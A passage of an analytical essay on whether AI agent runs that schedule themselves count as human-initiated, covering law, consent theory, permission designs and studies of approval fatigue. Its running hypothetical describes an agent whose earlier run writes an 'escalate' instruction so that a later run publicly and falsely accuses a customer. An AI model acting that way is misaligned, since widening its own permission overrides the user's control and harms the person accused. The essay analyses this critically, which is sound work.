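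Agents of this kind are now reaching the public. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* advertises a personal agent, in preview since autumn 2026, that handles a user's "inbox, calendar and follow-ups", which is roughly the job Dana gave. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that the agent's browser identifies itself to websites as "claude-agent". From this, a site owner can tell that software is visiting, but not whether anyone has just asked it to. Anthropic promises that three named robots will obey robots.txt, and it deals separately with the browsers it hosts for agents like Duet.

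TollBit, which monitors bots and licenses content for publishers, has measured whether AI bots follow robots.txt. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026. On European sites, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers that TollBit identified reached addresses that the site had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. The sample covered 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

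TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Its figure includes the visits that OpenAI considers exempt, so it cannot show which side is right. A low count doesn't prove good behaviour either, because only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User and, as PPC Land observes, a fetcher can't break a rule that a site hasn't set. TollBit's previous report, as Digiday relayed it, found that 30% of AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt. That figure covers all AI bots, so it can't be used to show that compliance has improved since.

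Some site owners no longer depend on the fetcher's view of who started the visit. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, now sorts AI bots into search indexers, training-data collectors, and agents that act in real time on a person's behalf. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026 Cloudflare has by default blocked agents, including ChatGPT-User, from pages with advertisements on domains new to its network. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. The rule therefore depends on whether a person will see the page, which a person's request for it doesn't establish.

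A US court has also doubted that a user's permission is enough to let an agent into a website. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent for entering password-protected pages through customers' accounts. At a preliminary stage, the judge rejected the argument that a customer's right of access extends to the agent. The order against the developer is on hold during an appeal, so the question is still open. If the judge's view is upheld, a run could count entirely as Dana's act and still be trespass on a site Dana is allowed to use.

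### Contracts

Contract law doesn't require a human to have initiated anything. The E-SIGN Act, the US federal law of 2000 on electronic signatures, recognises "electronic agents" that can initiate actions themselves. The definition, as quoted by Baker McKenzie, covers programs or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to one, without a person reviewing or acting at the time.

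Even so, under the Act, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable. Baker McKenzie reads the clause as confirming that electronic agents can bind people while leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

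The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, goes further by allowing two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. According to the drafters' official comment, this includes the acts of a person's program, which they regarded as a tool with no will of its own. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and they expected courts to adapt the Act's definition of "electronic agent" if so. Run 4 is a modest example of a program devising new instructions for itself, since it wrote the instruction for run 5.

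The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL wrote for countries to adopt if they wish, lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. If they haven't agreed on one, the system's actions are attributed to the person who uses it for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't release that person. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

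Suppose that in run 3 the agent had offered Acme 10% off for payment within a week, and Acme had accepted. Under the model law, Dana would almost certainly have to honour the discount, even though Dana only learned of it afterwards, because businesses routinely make such offers and Acme had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had offered 95% off, Acme should have realised it was a mistake. The agent's action would still count as Dana's, but Acme could not hold Dana to the offer. This seems a sensible way to handle surprises because nobody has to work out what the agent intended.

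However, it helps only people who deal with the agent. A public accusation doesn't form or perform a contract, so these rules don't cover the harm in run 5.

### Payments

Card networks call a payment customer-initiated if the cardholder takes part in it, for instance by tapping a card or completing an online checkout. They call it merchant-initiated if the merchant charges a stored card under an agreement the cardholder made earlier, as a gym does for its monthly fee.

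A merchant-initiated charge therefore works like a YouMail reply, in that a person sets a rule and a machine later acts on it. The FCC concluded that the initiator was the person who set the rule, while the card networks say it is the business running the machine. The card networks still require the later charge to be based on the customer's agreement, and the merchant normally has to identify the original transaction in which the customer took part.

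Visa's rules provide for unscheduled charges, such as topping up a road-toll account whenever the balance falls below a set amount. Such a charge resembles an agent-timed run, but the toll company follows a condition that the customer could read beforehand, while Dana's agent makes a new judgment each time it runs.

If Acme had left its card details with Dana and agreed that Dana could charge overdue invoices, a charge during run 3 would be merchant-initiated. The card network would treat it the same way whether Dana or the agent had picked the day. The categories work less well when the agent is spending Dana's money, because no merchant has started a charge on a stored card and Dana isn't taking part. Newer designs such as the AP2 payment protocol are meant to cover this case with permissions that the user signs in advance.

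Legislators may let later bank payments go ahead without the payer but require protection for the payer in return. Under the European Union's 2015 payment services directive, a payer normally has to pass a strong identity check when initiating an electronic payment. Payments that the recipient initiates generally do not need this check once the payer has approved the arrangement. Instead, the payer has eight weeks to claim a refund if the original permission did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected.

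In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who authorise electronic transfers in advance. The consumer has to sign or similarly authenticate the authorisation, and can stop a transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. If the amount will vary, the consumer is entitled to ten days' notice. These rules apply to personal accounts, so they would not cover Dana's business account. They also cover only transfers that recur at "substantially regular intervals", which includes a payment every Monday but not payments on days that an agent chooses. The right to advance notice therefore covers the payments that are already easiest to predict. Similar protection for self-scheduled runs would have to require notice each time the agent sets a new timer, instead of notice based on a calendar.

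### Where the rules agree and conflict

| Rules | User-scheduled run | Agent-timed run | Agent-chosen run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone calls, on the FCC's 2015 view | The user initiates | The user probably initiates | Probably not the user, unless the user's own equipment places the call |
| Web fetches, on Google's view | The user initiates | The user probably initiates, as with Feedfetcher | Unclear how far the original request extends |
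| Contracts | The user is bound | The user is bound | The user is bound, unless the other party should have known better (UNCITRAL) |
| Payments under an advance agreement | The customer permits, the merchant initiates | The same on cards, but outside Regulation E's rules on regular transfers | Covered only if the agreement extends to that kind of payment |

None of these laws or practices treats the immediate trigger as decisive. Under them, a person can send a text, fetch a page, make a contract or pay a bill while asleep. Perplexity's argument about fetching on demand comes closest to requiring a person's involvement at the time, but it is a company's argument about its own product. In every case, there is also a person or company behind the act. Even the E-SIGN Act, which refers to programs initiating actions, does so as part of determining which person is bound.

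But these rules use the word "initiate" for different roles. When someone gives permission and a machine acts on it later, the initiator under the FCC's order is the person who gave permission; under card rules, it is the business with the machine; and under E-SIGN, it is the machine itself. So citing any one of them proves very little about whether self-scheduled runs are human-initiated.

Much of the disagreement arises because the label "initiator" has different consequences in each setting. Under telephone rules, the initiator is liable for unlawful calls, while on the web, having a human initiator exempts a program from robots.txt, a site's request that programs stay out. A developer therefore has an incentive to call Dana the initiator in both settings, since Dana would then be liable for the calls and the developer's fetcher could ignore robots.txt. This incentive is a reason to be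 wary of developers' own definitions, including Google's generous account of Feedfetcher. Anthropic's policy shows that a company can call a request user-initiated without claiming the exemption.

The rules also differ on acts the user didn't expect. Under the UNCITRAL model law, such an act is still attributed to the user, whose protection depends on what the other party should have known. The European refund depends on what the payer could have expected, regardless of what the merchant knew. The FCC looks at who made the choices, so an act that surprises the user because the software chose it is likely to be attributed to someone else.

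Several of these rules could apply to a single run. Suppose run 5 had placed an order with a press-release service to publish its accusation, then phoned Acme's customers from the developer's servers to read it out. Dana would probably owe the service its fee, because the service had no reason to doubt the order. Under the reasoning in Glide, Dana would probably not have initiated the calls.

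## What does "follow up as needed" authorise?

Even if "follow up as needed" covers run 5, Dana may not have started it, because permitting an action is different from initiating it. If a landlord tells a letting agent to "deal with repairs" and the letting agent phones a plumber some weeks later, the landlord permitted the call but didn't make it. Nor does initiating an action show that it was permitted. A tenant could phone the plumber without permission and promise that the landlord will pay.

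By writing "follow up as needed", Dana gives the agent both consent and authority. Because Dana consented, Dana can't complain afterwards that the agent opened the mailbox, signed Dana's name or ran up a modest computing bill. Authority lets the agent act for Dana toward other people, for example by promising Acme a discount that Dana then has to honour. Neither affects Acme's own rights. If Dana had written "go public if they don't pay", the permission would have covered run 5, but Acme's complaint about a false accusation would have been just as strong.

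Dana also can't delegate privileges that Dana doesn't have. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic analysis of agents that work inside people's online accounts, discuss a user's right to have software exercise privileges the user already holds. They say the claim to this right fails if the software exceeds the user's privileges or the user cannot stop it. Dana could in principle revoke a permission given in March and forgotten by June, but would first have to remember that the agent still runs.

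### How far a vague permission reaches

The philosopher Tom Dougherty has given two different accounts of what determines the scope of consent. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), he held that people waive the rights they intend to waive. On that view, run 5 falls outside the permission unless Dana meant to allow that sort of thing. But Dana probably had no intention either way about publicity, because someone who spends ten seconds on an overdue invoice doesn't think through every later step.

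In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Dougherty starts from the idea that the purpose of consent is to let the person who receives it justify their actions by pointing to it. An unexpressed wish can't serve that purpose, so he takes consent to be behaviour that expresses a person's will, and concludes that its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. Suppose Dana dislikes sending business email at weekends but has never said so, and the agent sends a reminder on a Saturday. The agent overstepped if Dana's intentions determine the scope of the consent, but not if the evidence does.

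The later view suits AI agents better, since a model has only evidence to go on. That evidence should include whatever the agent received earlier and could have kept. Run 5 may have received only run 4's note to escalate, and on that evidence alone a public complaint looks less outlandish. But it would be strange if software could widen Dana's permission by discarding Dana's own words.

American agency law applies a similar standard to people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. This authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. An agent who knows what the principal meant must follow that meaning. Otherwise,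 the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal in context.

For Dana's agent, incidental acts would include finding the address of Acme's accounts department and attaching a copy of the invoice. They would also include setting timers, because nobody can follow up without some later occasion to do it. The same argument doesn't extend to run 5, since businesses get invoices paid every day without publicly accusing anyone. The Restatement's commentary adds that a reasonable agent should consider whether the principal really meant to authorise side acts with major legal consequences. A public accusation that may be defamatory is surely one of those. (Acting without authority does not always protect the principal from outsiders' claims, because vicarious liability has rules of its own.)

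The Restatement assesses the agent's understanding "when the agent determines how to act". An agent that runs repeatedly over several weeks therefore needs a reasonable reading of what Dana wants at each run, because a reading that was sensible in run 1 may not be by run 4.

Authority can also end without anyone revoking it, once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If Acme files for bankruptcy in the United States, for example, the law generally bars creditors from trying to collect the debt, and an agent that learns of the filing should stop even if Dana says nothing. Under the earlier *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), authority with no stated term also ends after a reasonable period. A reminder after a month is ordinary, but one sent three years later by a timer that nobody cancelled would need a new instruction.

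Acme's payment is a less obvious case. The test is what the agent should have concluded, and the payment was misfiled in Dana's files. Sending a reminder to a customer who has already paid can therefore be a mistake that the agent had authority to make. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that a principal bears the consequences of an agent's mistakes within the scope of authority, including judgment calls the principal would not have made.

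Cheong and colleagues mainly argue, however, that agency law doesn't fit AI. It assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the company that trained the model, the host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The duty of obedience also requires agents to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, and Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents routinely fail at both. These are good reasons not to treat Dana's software as a legal agent. But the Restatement's test is still useful for interpreting Dana's instruction, because we can ask, without assuming that the software believes anything, what a reasonable person in its position would have understood.

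### Specific, broad and blanket consent

Data protection law leaves less to reasonable interpretation and shows what a stricter standard might look like. Under the European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence does not count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR's definition does not govern Dana's instruction, because it covers consent from the person whose data is to be used, which here would be Acme's buyer.

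Even this standard would not clearly exclude run 5. The GDPR requires consent to specific purposes, not to each act, so someone who signs up for a shop's newsletter doesn't have to approve each issue. "Getting Acme's invoice paid" is a fairly specific purpose, and the public accusation served it. To clearly exclude run 5, a rule for agents modelled on the GDPR would also have to require consent to specific means and recipients.

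Medical researchers have argued about vaguer permissions for decades, because people donate blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet. *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (Grady et al., 2015) distinguishes blanket consent, which has no limits, from broad consent, which covers an unspecified range of future studies with some restrictions. It recommends broad consent if someone oversees the later studies and researchers stay in touch with donors where feasible. The GDPR's preamble similarly accepts consent to "certain areas of scientific research" because researchers often cannot fully state their purposes when they collect the data.

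One criticism of broad consent is that donors can't be well informed about research that nobody has planned. Vilhjálmur Árnason argued in *Coding and Consent* (2004), a paper on Iceland's national health database, that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. Mats Hansson and colleagues answered this kind of worry in *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?* (2006), defending broad consent as long as researchers handle the data safely, donors can withdraw and an ethics board approves each new study.

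That defence depends heavily on the ethics board, and Dana's arrangement has no equivalent. The instruction is about as vague as a donor's consent form, but nobody independent reviews run 5 before it starts. Dana could make up for this by stating limits, which would turn the general consent into a bounded mandate. The software could instead provide a reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, though a classifier might not flag a well-written post. Third parties also have more at stake here than in most biobank studies, because the agent's acts are directed at them.

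### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, put the idea of a bounded mandate into mathematical form. They define a delegation envelope as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, because someone has approved the rules in advance. An action in their sense includes its content, the tool and the time. Emailing a complaint to Acme on Tuesday and posting the same words on a public page on Friday are therefore different actions. At time t, the envelope is:

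D_t = { a ∈ A_t : σ_t(a) ∧ ε_t(a) ∧ π_t(a) ∧ ι_t(a) }

Here A_t is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". An action a belongs to the envelope only if it fits the task (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and has the necessary institutional authority (ι).

In their main example, an agent must rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those limits, it may hold a fare and draft a notification. It must ask about a fare increase close to $200, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international itinerary without approval.

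Dana never wrote rules like these. A fair reconstruction might allow polite emails to Acme, at most one every three days, with the accounts checked before each one. Those rules would apply to three of the acts in Dana's story as follows.

| Act | Fits the task? | Admissible evidence? | Permitted method? | Authority from Dana? | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs 1 to 4: email reminders | Yes | Yes, if a look at the accounts is enough | Yes | Yes | Inside |
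| An email offering Acme 10% off for prompt payment | Yes | As above | Yes | Unclear: the offer is common but costs Dana money | At the edge, so the agent should ask |
| Run 5: the public accusation | Doubtful | No: an accusation needs better proof than a reminder | No | No | Outside |

Dana would probably have to honour the discount even if the agent offered it without asking. But that obligation protects Acme, and does not settle whether Dana had permitted the offer.

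The evidence condition is especially useful here because the agent's basic mistake was concluding that Acme had not paid. In the travel example, the agent must reject outdated policy documents and may only use airline availability data less than 15 minutes old. If Dana's rules had required a bank statement from the same day, the agent might have found Acme's payment and stopped.

The formula puts every action either inside the envelope or outside it, which leaves no edge at which to ask. Armesto and Kolb also give a version for cases where the agent can't be sure that the conditions hold:

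D_t^α = { a ∈ A_t : Pr[σ_t(a) ∧ ε_t(a) ∧ π_t(a) ∧ ι_t(a)] ≥ α(R(a)) }

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a reminder requires a confidence of 0.8 and a public post requires 0.99. An agent that is 90% confident that all four conditions hold is allowed to send the reminder but not to publish the post. It makes most sense for the agent to ask Dana when its confidence is just below the threshold. The weak point is the confidence estimate. If the model supplies it, an agent that is wrongly certain that Acme has not paid may be just as certain that it is allowed to say so in public.

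Neither formula determines what Dana meant. Somebody still has to write the conditions, and if the model fills them in from "follow up as needed", it is deciding for itself what it may do. The more modest benefit of the framework is that writing the conditions down makes it obvious which ones Dana never settled. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops such systems, present no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many failures envelopes would prevent.

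### How scope erodes along a chain

Permission for each step does not imply permission for the whole sequence. An institution may let the same employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid anyone to do both in one workflow. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on sequences, which covers matters such as order and cumulative risk. Dana's case needs such a condition too, because any single reminder may be fine while thirty in a month would be harassment. Checking only the email sent in each run would not reveal the problem.

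Scope can also widen gradually as one run writes the instruction for the next. Run 1 might start from "send a polite reminder", run 3 from "send a firmer one" and run 5 from "escalate". Each is a small change from the previous note, but the last is far from what Dana wrote. Drawing on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that one instruction can set off a long chain of dependent actions, and that attribution gets harder at each step.

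A simple calculation illustrates how small risks build up. Suppose each run stays in scope with probability 0.98, given that the runs before it did. The probability that all of the first n runs stay in scope is then 0.98 multiplied by itself n times:

- 5 runs: 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90
- 50 runs: 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The probability that every run so far has stayed in scope falls below one half at run 35. For a 95% chance that all 50 runs stay in scope, each run would need a probability of about 0.999 of doing so.

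The 0.98 figure is an assumption, and a real rate would be unlikely to stay constant. It might fall as Acme ignores reminders and the agent runs out of mild options, or rise if Dana reads the emails and corrects the agent. The calculation also weights all breaches equally, from a reminder sent a day too early to a public accusation.

What happens after the first breach depends on the software. If every run rereads Dana's original message, run 13 can return to the task after run 12 has strayed. If each run works only from the previous run's note, run 13 starts from wherever run 12 ended up. Even if a first breach is equally likely in both designs, the damage would be very different.

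Security researchers have a partial remedy called attenuation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds it into a system for controlling what agents can access. Permissions must narrow at each link in a chain of delegation, and they can carry conditions such as an expiry time. If the same rule applied between runs, run 4 could never give run 5 more permissions than it had itself. Many apps now access people's accounts through tokens that record a user's consent to a fixed list of actions. Ibrahim and Li think such lists suit agents poorly, because an agent can come up with an action that nobody listed. They would rather limit the resources an agent can touch, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets.

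If Dana's agent had had no access to public websites, it could not have posted the accusation, whatever run 4 had written. But access limits do little to prevent harm that comes from the wording of a message, because an agent that is allowed to email Acme can send either a polite reminder or a threat.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets rules for how its models should interpret instructions, requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" for complex tasks. The scope has to establish which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The assistant may not leave that scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, or pursue the user's goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for instance, it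 can suggest what to say but must not message the peer on its own initiative. The document separately forbids the assistant to act as an enforcer of law or morality, and publicly accusing a supposed non-payer comes close to that.

By these standards, the problem began before run 5, because "follow up as needed" has no time limit. Every scope must include a time after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes terms including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then checks them with the user before booking anything. Dana's agent could have done the same by proposing, say, email-only reminders for four weeks. OpenAI does not want scopes so narrow that users start approving everything automatically.

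In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. In Dougherty's terms, this gives the model more evidence for interpreting Dana's instruction.

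But the new version distinguishes evidence about what someone wants from a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage under which the model may help users reflect but may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". By that reasoning, an agent that correctly predicts Dana would approve of going public still has to ask. A good guess alone would not be enough under the Restatement either. It bases authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, but it requires that belief to rest on something the principal has said or done.

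Mowshowitz, a commentator who compared the two versions, considers them similar overall but regrets that users can now override the principle of controlling side effects. If Dana had typed "don't worry about side effects", the agent could give that more weight than before, although the change may make little practical difference. The new version also prohibits the model from getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action. That should cover an agent that leaves a note for its next run to do something the current run isn't allowed to do.

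Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to judgment. It says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should avoid high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for "would prohibit if asked". On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for a person, such as by making reversible choices, but should be especially willing to pause just before a destructive action. If an agent without the power to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and authority to approve cannot grow as it passes down a chain of agents. On the same principle, run 4's "escalate" would be only an inaccurate report of Dana's wishes.

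Claude Code's built-in maintenance prompt contains a more concrete rule. According to Anthropic, irreversible actions such as pushing code or deleting files go ahead only when they "continue something the transcript already authorized". This would exclude run 5, since Dana never authorised any publication. But a transcript also contains the model's own text. If run 4's note counted as authorisation, the agent could give itself permission in one run and act on it in the next. The rule therefore works only if a person has to give the authorisation, as in Anthropic's cloud tasks, where a stored prompt cannot serve as approval.

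Anthropic also lets users replace the built-in prompt with their own file, and edits to that file take effect at the next iteration. A user who notices the reminders getting harsher can add "email only, no threats" while the loop is still running.

### Is general consent enough?

The best argument for general consent is that every permission is general to some degree. Even someone who approves the exact text of an email leaves the moment of sending to somebody else. Dana left more open, with good reason, since the point of delegating was to stop thinking about Acme's invoice. Business owners give human bookkeepers equally vague instructions all the time, and nobody considers them void. Custom and context supply limits that the words leave out, which is how the Restatement can work without a list of forbidden acts. On this view, Dana's permission was valid and run 5 exceeded it.

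The best objection is that those unstated limits work because the bookkeeper knows roughly what Dana knows and can ask a quick question when unsure, whereas the agent may have only Dana's sentence. Onora O'Neill pointed out in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that people who consent to something under one description do not consent to everything it entails or causes. A reminder, a solicitor's letter and a public accusation could all count as "following up", but agreeing to the phrase does not mean agreeing to each of them. "As needed" adds to the problem because it leaves the agent to judge how far its own permission extends, so each time the agent decides that more is needed, the permission grows without Dana doing anything.

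This objection is convincing about means but much less so about timing. Dana could easily foresee what might happen if the agent chose the days, since the worst result was a reminder that came too early or too late, but not what might happen if it also chose the methods and the audience. General consent is therefore enough for runs 1 to 4 and for incidental acts such as attaching the invoice. It is a poor basis for an agent-chosen run that spends money, does something irreversible or brings in new people. Dana would need to have approved that kind of act in advance or to approve it when it comes up.

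## Is one general consent better or worse than confirming each run?

Instead of telling the agent to "follow up as needed", Dana could have required it to ask before every run or every new timer, which is called per-trigger confirmation. Dana could also have agreed to a bounded mandate, such as letting the agent email only Acme and requiring it to stop after four weeks.

| | General consent | Per-trigger confirmation | Bounded mandate |
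| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Dana knows when agreeing | The goal, but not the means | The next step, as far as the prompt describes it | The limits, but not which steps the agent will take within them |
| Cost in attention | A few seconds, once | A decision for every run | A few minutes at the start, then a decision whenever the agent reaches a limit |
| Harms it stops | None by itself | Those Dana notices in the prompt | Those that break a limit which software can check |
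| Decision test | Fails for agent-chosen runs | Passes if Dana understands what the run will do | Passes for whatever the limits fix |
| Control test | Fails unless the software shows planned runs | Passes if Dana pays attention | Passes if Dana also gets notice of planned runs |

Per-trigger confirmation may be safer than one general consent because it gives Dana a chance to stop every run. Whether Dana would use that chance depends on how people respond to prompts, which several studies measured in 2026. Those studies tested prompts about single actions, such as running a command or sending a file. A whole run is harder to confirm, because the agent may not yet have worked out what it will do. If Dana approves run 5 as "check on Acme and take the next step", the model still decides later whether to publish.

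### What a prompt tells people

Many confirmation prompts show users very little about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking request permits whatever code the script contains.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In the paper's main example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

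| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

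People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information, though they took longer and refused slightly more safe requests. Arranging the facts around the consequence may also have helped, but the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the rearranged version.

A good prompt for run 5 would therefore show Dana's original words, the full accusation, the page it would appear on and the evidence that Acme had not paid. Dana would at least see that the agent was about to publish something. The prompt still wouldn't reveal the misfiled payment unless the evidence led Dana to check it.

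### Approval fatigue

People who get many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, a habit called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer might approve just as many.

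A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

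Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The classifier also did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It could easily make the same mistake with "follow up as needed".

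Users report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing themselves.

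Many people eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts. A rule that every run needs confirmation can therefore turn into general consent, even if nobody chose that at the start.

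People sometimes switch prompts off for reasons other than fatigue. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, summarised by jc-aiwiki, the use of full auto-approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may be people changing the settings to suit themselves. Such supervision works poorly for self-scheduled runs, since Dana is unlikely to be watching when the timer goes off.

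Confirmation worked much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to confirm every action blocked 59.6% of those that overreached. They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers, who had to spot a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's prompts used plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third described something the agent shouldn't have been doing.

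Dana's case is closer to Yan's study, because five prompts about one invoice over several weeks would tire nobody. A business that confirmed every run for hundreds of invoices would be closer to Anthropic's. Even in Yan's study, 7 of the 34 people who confirmed every action let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, which was the action most like run 5.

### Does a habitual click make a run human-initiated?

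Suppose Dana clicks to approve run 5 without reading the prompt. If the click starts the run, the run passes the immediate-trigger test. It arguably passes the authorisation test too, since the law often holds people to documents they signed without reading.

The decision test is harder to apply, because an act done out of habit can still be someone's decision. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, but this is still the driver's decision because the driver would notice and stop if the car made a terrible noise. By the same reasoning, Dana's click is a decision about run 5 only if Dana would have refused a sufficiently different request.

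Someone who would approve any run isn't making a decision about the particular run they approve. They decided earlier to let the agent carry on, and each click repeats that decision, so a run approved this way is no more human-initiated than the same run under general consent. Many of the clicks in Anthropic's study were probably of this kind, since about 95% of testers approved the dangerous command once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Some of them may have read the command and misunderstood it, rather than approving it automatically.

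Saying that people don't decide what they approve unread need not reward carelessness, because failing to check can itself be a fault. Dana might deserve blame for approving everything unread, even though Dana did not decide to publish the accusation.

If Dana reads the accusation, believes it and approves it, run 5 passes the decision test even though the accusation is false, because Dana has still decided whether to publish, what to say and where to say it.

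Software should also be careful about what it infers from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Even if Dana had read and approved all four reminders, software could not infer Dana's view of a public accusation from those approvals.

### When a confirmation is worth its cost

Asking for confirmation pays when:

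catch rate × chance of harm × loss > cost of attention

Suppose a run has a 2% chance of causing a $200 loss, and the time Dana would spend reviewing it is worth $1. The expected loss without review is 0.02 × $200 = $4. Reviewing the run is therefore worthwhile only if Dana would catch more than a quarter of the harmful runs.

| Catch rate | Expected saving | After $1 of attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
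| 70%, for illustration | $2.80 | $1.80 gain |
| 59.6%, as in Yan's study | $2.38 | $1.38 gain |
| 20%, for illustration | $0.80 | $0.20 loss |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study | $0.54 | $0.46 loss |
| 5%, as in Anthropic's study after 50 or more prompts | $0.20 | $0.80 loss |

The result depends heavily on how much a person's attention is worth. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which costs 13 cents at $60 an hour. At that price, confirming each run would be worthwhile even with a 5% catch rate. But a prompt that interrupts other work costs more than the time spent answering it, and it probably makes the person less attentive to the next one. The formula also leaves out the cost of wrongly stopping a good run.

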